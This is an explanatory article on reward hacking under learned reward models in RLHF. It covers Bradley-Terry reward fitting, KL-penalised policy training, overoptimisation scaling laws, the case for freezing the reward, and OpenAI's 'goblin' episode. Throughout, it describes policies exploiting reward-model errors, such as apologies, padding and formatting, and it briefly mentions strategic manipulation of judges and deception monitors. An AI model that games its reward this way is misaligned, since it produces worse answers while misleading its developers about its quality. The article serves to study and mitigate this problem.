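# Reward hacking under a learned reward model, and freezing the reward as a remedy

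## What a learned reward is and what it means to freeze it

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn a higher one. In chess, a programmer can write a rule that calculates the reward. No one knows how to write such a rule for a good summary or a helpful answer, and asking a person to score every output would cost too much, since a single training run can involve millions of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model to score the outputs instead. People compare thousands of outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose. Its predictions serve as the reward. The system trained on these scores is called the policy, and in most current work it is a language model.

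A reward model approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to score well by exploiting errors in that approximation. One proposed remedy is to freeze the reward, which means that the developer does not update the reward model's parameters (its numerical weights) while the policy is learning.

### Fitting the reward model

The usual pipeline starts from a language model that has been trained to imitate answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Models then write two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change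 and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A reward model trains on the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not on the reason for the choice. This label is equally consistent with a preference for correct names, for length, or for polite caveats.

Teams collect the comparisons in different ways. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four responses (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

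The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

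$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one that lost. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

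Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model ranks it correctly by one point, and 1.31 if the model ranks it wrongly by one point. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Developers set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

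The InstructGPT researchers tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on four groups at a time, and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Such a reward model is therefore wrong about an individual choice more than a quarter of the time, though much of that error reflects disagreement among people rather than a defect in the model.

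### Training the policy on the score

The policy, written $\pi$, begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy does not train on the score alone, however. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

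$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the starting policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In practice developers apply the penalty response by response:

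$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 1% and the policy has raised this to 10%. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so the penalty lowers the response's score by $2.3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data.

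For a fixed reward the objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues write down:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential magnifies errors in the score. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to a standard deviation of one, and for news summaries they set $\beta$ to 0.1. With these settings, if the reward model scores a response one standard deviation too high, the optimal policy gives that response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the relative weight it would have with a correct score. The formula shows the direction and strength of the pressure on the policy, but real training does not get that far. In a test with a known reward, their policies still fell well short of the optimum after two million samples.

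### Proxy reward and true reward

The policy trains on a score called the proxy reward. In the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the score is called a proxy because it is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. The true reward is what the designers want, and the policy never observes it in training.

Experimenters need to measure the true reward, but human judgement is slow and costly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold reward model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores while tracking the gold model's scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting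 scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A gold reward model is still not the true reward, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people intend.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail the intended task. A policy that pads its summaries because the reward model scores longer ones higher is hacking its reward. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Many researchers, including Aouad and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably, but a policy can hack its reward before overoptimisation begins. It may pad its summaries and still improve overall, as long as gains in accuracy outweigh the padding, and overoptimisation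 begins when they no longer do. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation using human judges. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less as optimisation continued, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### What freezing fixes, and what it leaves free

A frozen reward model is a stationary target because it gives the same response to the same prompt the same score at every step of training. But the policy keeps changing, and so do the outputs that the reward model has to score. If labellers compared outputs from the starting model, and the policy now writes quite differently, the scores are extrapolations. Freezing does not prevent this distribution shift, which is the growing difference between the reward model's training data and the policy's current outputs.

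A typical run contains two frozen networks that are easily confused. The reference model assigns probabilities to responses, and the KL penalty uses these to measure how far the policy has moved from it. Only the reward model judges whether a response is good, using what it learned from the labellers' comparisons. Developers can freeze either network without the other, so a frozen reference model does not imply a frozen reward. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept the reference model fixed while they retrained the reward model 19 times. Gao and colleagues froze the reward and, in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, set the KL penalty to zero, using the reference model only to measure how far the policy had moved.

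PPO uses a value function, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. Stiennon and colleagues initialized theirs with the reward model's parameters, then trained it along with the policy. So a copy of the reward model changed throughout the run, while the reward model itself stayed frozen.

### How practice moved towards a fixed reward

Early work kept updating the reward model during training instead of freezing it. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. As the agent acted, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far and passing its new parameters to the agent. The researchers collected comparisons throughout training partly because this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

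Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in online and offline versions. In the online version, they retrained the reward model during the policy's run, on comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. In the offline version, they trained it once, on outputs from the original model. Online collection mattered for summarisation and made little difference on simpler style tasks, but the team still wanted to abandon it. The interleaved system was complicated to build, and a bug in one part broke the whole run. Quality control was also harder, because by the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. They proposed working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy "with r frozen", and then collecting new comparisons from the new policy.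 Their reasons were practical, and they did not claim that a frozen reward would be harder to exploit.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batch approach the following year. The InstructGPT pipeline also allows repeated rounds, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so it is close to training the reward once and then freezing it. In 2026 Liu and colleagues described the two-stage sequence, reward model first and policy second, as the standard framework.

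Four arrangements are now in use or under discussion.

| Arrangement | When the reward's parameters change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen for the whole run | Never, once policy training begins | Ziegler and colleagues, offline runs: one reward model, fitted to the original model's outputs |
| Frozen within rounds, retrained between them (iterated RLHF) | Between rounds, on fresh comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues: large batches of labels, then retraining on all data so far |
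| Co-trained with the policy | During the policy's own run | Christiano and colleagues: reward model and game-playing agent learn side by side |
| Frozen monitor or probe that supplies part of the reward | Never for the monitor; the rest of the reward may change | A developer trains a classifier to flag deceptive answers, fixes it, and deducts a penalty for each flag |

The difference between retraining in rounds and co-training is partly a matter of degree. The online reward model of Ziegler and colleagues also stayed fixed between retrainings, but it counts as co-training here because the policy's run continued across the changes. The same team tried using a single network as both policy and reward model, hoping the reward would stay strong enough to resist exploitation. They could not make this work, as the reward model had at most 60,000 labels and overfitted, while the policy had two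 million episodes to learn from. Retraining does not always require new human labels. For example, RLP-SPG, a baseline in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), samples outputs from the policy, attaches synthetic labels, and retrains the reward model on the result.

A monitor is a classifier or judge that flags unwanted behaviour. When it is used in training, the reward takes a form such as $r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\, m(x,y)$, where $m$ is the monitor's output and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes before its output. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, freezing the probe's weights does not by itself keep the reward fixed, because training changes the activations and the same response can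 later receive a different score.

One argument for freezing the reward is that a policy learns more reliably when its reward doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues, whose reward kept changing, chose learning algorithms that could tolerate this. Another argument is that freezing prevents the policy from influencing its own reward. If the reward model kept training on the policy's outputs, the policy could change the reward through what it produced.

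## How a policy finds and exploits errors in a learned reward

A policy can exploit its reward model without any information about it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned from preference data to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning the policy apologised persistently, its scores rose, and the run eventually collapsed. The reward model could easily have learned to favour apologies if they were more common in the winning responses than in the losing ones.

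### How an update reinforces an error

Nothing unusual has to happen in training for this to occur. The ordinary update, which pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, is enough.

In many current algorithms, the size of the push depends on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. One of the methods that Huang and colleagues use, called RLOO, subtracts from each response's score the average score of the rest of its group:

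$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of response $j$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The result is the response's advantage, and training makes the response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table below shows this calculation for an invented group of four responses. The reward model scores three of them correctly and gives the fourth 1.2 points too many because it contains an apology.

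| Response | True quality | Score | Advantage if all scores were correct | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Accurate but brief | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Vague, with an apology | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.40 | +0.80 |

The vague apology now gets the most reinforcement of the four responses. The error also affects the responses that the reward model scored correctly. The inflated score raises the average that each score is compared with, so the accurate but brief answer becomes less likely when it should have become slightly more likely.

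Small increases in the odds of a response compound over many updates. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses contain an apology, and each update multiplies the odds of an apology by 1.1. After 50 updates, 54% of responses contain one, and after 100 updates, 99% do. Errors that make the reward model score some responses too low don't cancel this out, because the policy produces those responses less often and the errors soon hardly affect training, while it keeps producing the responses that are scored too high.

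Once every response in the group contains an apology, including one no longer gives a response an advantage. A response with two apologies may still score higher, and one with three higher again. The policy's samples therefore move towards responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as the general pattern in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: early in training a high score usually goes with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of responses that the training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial traits.

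*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard explanations for overoptimisation. The reward model may give poor responses high scores because they are unlike anything it trained on, or it may have learned a spurious correlation from its training data. The apology case could involve both. A spurious correlation would lead the policy to apologise more, and the reward model would lack the data on heavily apologetic responses needed to correct this.

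A policy will drift towards whatever its reward model overscores, even if it intends nothing and has no representation of the reward model. Gao and colleagues use a separate term, adversarial Goodhart, for cases where a policy actively manipulates its proxy, and in 2022 they did not think their models were capable of this. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey does include strategic manipulation of a judge's biases among the forms of reward hacking in large models.

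### The selection effect

The simplest way to measure the effect is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a developer draws $n$ responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect comes only from selection.

Suppose that the true quality $X$ of a response and the reward model's error $Z$ are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is unbiased, since its error averages zero across all responses. The proxy score $S = X + Z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average proxy score of $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$.

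How much of that is real? For normal variables with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Because the two variances are equal in this example, the winning response's score is half true quality and half error, about 1.77 each.

| Responses sampled | Proxy score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Error in the winner's score |
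|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The error in the last column comes entirely from choosing the highest score, because a response is more likely to be chosen if the reward model happened to overrate it. A noisier reward model raises the chosen response's proxy score but lowers its true quality. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead of 1, the best of 100 responses has a proxy score of 5.61 and a true quality of 1.12. With a perfect reward model, it would have a true quality of 2.51.

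Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### What makes true quality fall

In the table above, true quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. In their experiments, the gold reward eventually fell, so they conclude that real reward models must violate these assumptions.

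The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a response scores 10, and its score is the sum of its quality and an error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely explanation is 5 points of each, which is about 72 billion times as probable as 10 points of one and none of the other. If the error is heavy-tailed, an error of about 10 points becomes the more likely explanation, and the response is probably of ordinary quality. As selection gets more intense, the expected quality of the highest-scoring response falls back towards the average.

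In a simplified example, suppose that true quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the score equals true quality, except that one response in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 extra points. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected quality of about 2.27. For 1,000 responses, this falls to about 1.37, because 63% of batches that size contain at least one faulty score, and a response with a faulty score always ranks first. Yet this reward model would look almost perfect in an ordinary test, picking the better of two random responses 99.9% of the time, whereas the InstructGPT reward models predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. Accuracy on random pairs provides very little information about the few responses that heavy optimisation will select.

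Quality also falls when the reward model's errors give worse answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learned that longer is better without limit. Past a certain length, each added sentence raises the score but lowers the quality. They call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments.

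Exploiting a spurious correlation does not always lower true quality. If length merely correlates with good answers and does no harm, a policy that writes longer answers raises its score while true quality stalls. Quality falls only if the exploited trait is itself harmful or displaces something useful.

### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can optimise a frozen reward before the true reward starts to fall. They used a gold reward model as the true reward and scaled it so that the starting policy averaged zero. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

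They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that a simple formula fitted the gold reward for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ governs the initial gain and $\beta$ governs the decline that eventually overtakes it. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

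For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold reward in the reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e \approx 2.72$, where the derivative is zero. It returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} = e^2 \approx 7.39$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
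| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. Between a KL of 4 and a KL of 16, the policy keeps at least 90% of the best achievable gain, so stopping a little late reduces the gain only slightly. Stopping very late leaves the policy worse than it was before training. The proxy score does not reflect this decline, since in the experiments it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

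Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, while $\alpha$ stayed about the same in the reinforcement learning runs. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the illustration, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

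More preference data also helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training the reward model on four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same data had no effect.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring about larger policies, but only two sizes were tested, both small by today's standards.

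At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with the standard KL penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

They also found that KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL from the original model grows only with the logarithm of $n$, reaching about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore reached the same proxy score at a much higher KL. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score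 instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from GPT-3 models, a single family of tasks and a gold model in place of people. The rise and fall has appeared elsewhere, even in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the starting point. The formula from 2022 fitted the curve well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain. In runs with a loose limit on KL, quality peaked after the first quarter of the data. Overoptimisation therefore occurred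 with only a fixed set of comparisons and no reward model to freeze or update.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most $K$. They prove that the expected gain in true reward over the starting policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

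$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt, a crude measure of how well the data carries over from one prompt to another.

The formula contains two limits. A policy that moves only a KL of $K$ from its starting point cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. With a KL of 8, for example, it can gain at most $4\sigma$. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others, so the policy can't do better than pick the best response among those compared. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The highest of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24.

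The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies raising it by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If $p$ is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit that the data places on the gain by about 38%.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their gold model. For each proxy, they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The trend also held when noise made a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking.

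The experiments are strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The team selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, which is closer to the best-of-$n$ experiments in the 2022 work than to its reinforcement learning experiments. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

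Their theory also explains why true reward levels off better than it explains why true reward falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, they construct a proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy never lowers the policy's expected true reward, however far it goes, though the gains run out. A trained reward model doesn't guarantee this, because it can be confidently wrong about responses unlike those in its data.

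Freezing the reward fixes the amount of comparison data before the policy starts training. If Aouad and colleagues are right, that amount roughly determines how far the policy can usefully move, and optimising for longer will not gain more from the same comparisons.

### What policies exploit in practice

Known exploits are often superficial. Huang and colleagues list response length, markdown formatting, and particular phrases and emojis. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because a reward model has to compress many aspects of quality into one number, which best preserves the traits that are easy to measure. These traits are also easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, since adding a bulleted list, for example, takes no knowledge of the subject.

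Rafailov and colleagues found some support for this in the case of length. In their DPO runs, the smallest model's learned preferences correlated much more strongly with response length than those of larger models did, which suggests that models of limited capacity rely on the simplest feature available. Overoptimisation continued, and may have got worse, when they added a penalty for length, so a developer who removes one exploit can't assume it was the only one.

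OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case from a deployed system. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

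OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained these creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI calls it a "reward signal" and does not describe how it worked. It was probably a learned reward or a language model acting as judge, since a rule for nerdy playfulness would be hard to write.

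This is a mild case of reward hacking, and some users may have liked the goblins. It is a useful example because its cause is well documented and it plainly involved no scheming. The designers wanted playful language, the reward favoured one particular kind, and training made that kind common.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when that prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI believes that later training made this worse, because some of the model's own outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned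 goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

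## The first case for freezing: a target that does not move

A developer who finds an error in a reward model could correct it while the policy is still training. But the policy and the rest of the training system have been learning from the old scores, so a correction would leave them partly out of date, which freezing the reward avoids.

### What goes wrong when the reward changes

PPO and similar algorithms reinforce responses that score higher than the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts a score of 2 on some prompt. The developer then retrains the reward model, and the new version scores every response one point lower. A response that used to score 2.5 now scores 1.5, below the prediction, so it becomes less likely when it should have become more likely. Until the value function adjusts, training makes almost every response the policy produces less likely. In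 the simplest algorithms these errors cancel out over many samples, but they make each update noisier.

The damage is greater in off-policy algorithms, which store past actions and their rewards in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If an exploit earned 2 points early in the run, the buffer still holds that reward after the developer fixes the reward model, and the policy keeps learning from it.

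Scores from different steps also stop being comparable, because retraining may shift the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5 across a retraining, the policy may have improved or the zero point may have moved.

Finally, the target may get harder to reach as the policy improves. In the method described in *RRC* (2026), a judge compares each response from a language model with several others, called anchors, and the reward depends on how many it beats. If the anchors come from the current policy, they get better as the policy does, so a response that beat eight of ten anchors early in training might beat only five of ten later. *RRC* argues that this makes training less stable and violates an assumption behind gradient ascent, that the function being maximized stays fixed. It therefore proposes drawing the anchors from a fixed reference model. But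 once the policy beats every anchor, all its responses get the same top score, and it can't learn anything more from the reward.

Some changes to a reward are harmless. Algorithms such as RLOO compare each response with others to the same prompt, so shifting every score by the same amount has no effect. A change does affect training when it alters the gaps between the scores, which can also reverse the order of the responses.

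### How earlier systems coped

Christiano and colleagues expected their reward to keep changing, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards. The versions they used update the policy from actions it has just taken and then discard them, so old scores do not accumulate. They kept the usual settings for these algorithms, except that for the simulated robots they adjusted the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. A policy that has settled into one behaviour under the old reward rarely tries anything else, so it may never reach a different behaviour that the new reward scores higher.

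They also rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread, which removes shifts in the scale. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on an initial set of comparisons before the policy started learning, because a policy trained on an untrained reward model might learn bad behavior that later training can't undo. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training tended to be less stable. Changes in the reward during training may explain the instability, but so may errors in the learned reward, and the experiment does not separate the two.

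Discarding experience is wasteful because the agent has to keep collecting more. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the replay buffer instead. Each time they updated the reward model, they used it to replace the stale reward of every action in the buffer, then continued training the policy and its value function on the corrected data. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons, made by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Over ten runs, relabelling the buffer improved performance significantly. On this task and two others, the full method, which also had the robot explore without any reward before training, did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

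In a later benchmark, *B-Pref*, the same group (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano's method, giving both the exploratory pre-training. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, including when the simulated teachers made mistakes.

Neither paper tests a frozen reward, so neither shows how much a changing reward harms training once the buffer is up to date. But together they show that a developer can largely fix stale scores by using extra computation to rescore old data. Stale scores are also a smaller problem for language models, because PPO and similar algorithms train mostly on responses the policy has just written. Rescoring can't stop the target from moving, though, which is the part of the argument that matters most for RLHF.

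### Rewards that move by design

Adversarial imitation learning is a good place to look for evidence because its reward changes throughout training. It trains a policy, often one that controls a simulated body, to copy recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, trains alongside the policy and learns to tell the expert's movements from the policy's. The policy earns reward for movements that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

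An ideal discriminator would give a movement $m$ the score

$$D(m) = \frac{p_E(m)}{p_E(m) + p_\pi(m)}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how often the expert and the policy make that movement. Take a step that accounts for 10% of the expert's recordings. If the policy makes it 1% of the time, it scores 0.91. At 10% it scores 0.5, and at 30% it scores 0.25. The reward for the same step falls as the policy makes it more often, and this is useful, because it stops the policy from repeating one convincing step for ever. If the developer froze the discriminator early on, the step would go on scoring 0.91 however much the policy overused it.

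Real discriminators are much less orderly than the formula. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk using AMP, a widely used adversarial method. They stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples but kept training the discriminator, and recorded the rewards the unchanged policy received. The rewards varied widely, though less later in training. Some of this variation may come from differences between walks, and the researchers report no matching measurement for a fixed reward.

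In a related experiment, they paused the policy and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 updates, the discriminator could tell the two sets of movements apart perfectly, and its scores for the policy's movements fell towards zero. If every movement scores zero, the policy cannot learn which ones were better.

Their alternative, NEAR, learns the reward before the policy starts training. The researchers add random noise to the expert's movements and train a network to point from each distorted movement back to the original. This gives them an energy function, which scores how close any movement is to the expert's and is learned without using the policy's movements. The table shows the average distance in metres between the policy's poses and the expert's, with the standard deviation across five runs. Lower is better.

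| Movement | Expert recordings | NEAR | AMP (moving reward) | Single fixed energy function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.18 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | not tested |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 1.38 ± 0.80 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | not tested |
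| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | not tested |

The last column shows whether the reward is really fixed. NEAR uses a series of energy functions, from coarse to fine, and switches to a finer one when the policy's reward has risen enough. Each function is frozen, but the policy's target still changes at every switch. The NEAR paper reports that the reward often dropped at these points, especially late in the series, and attributes some of the method's unpredictability to the switching.

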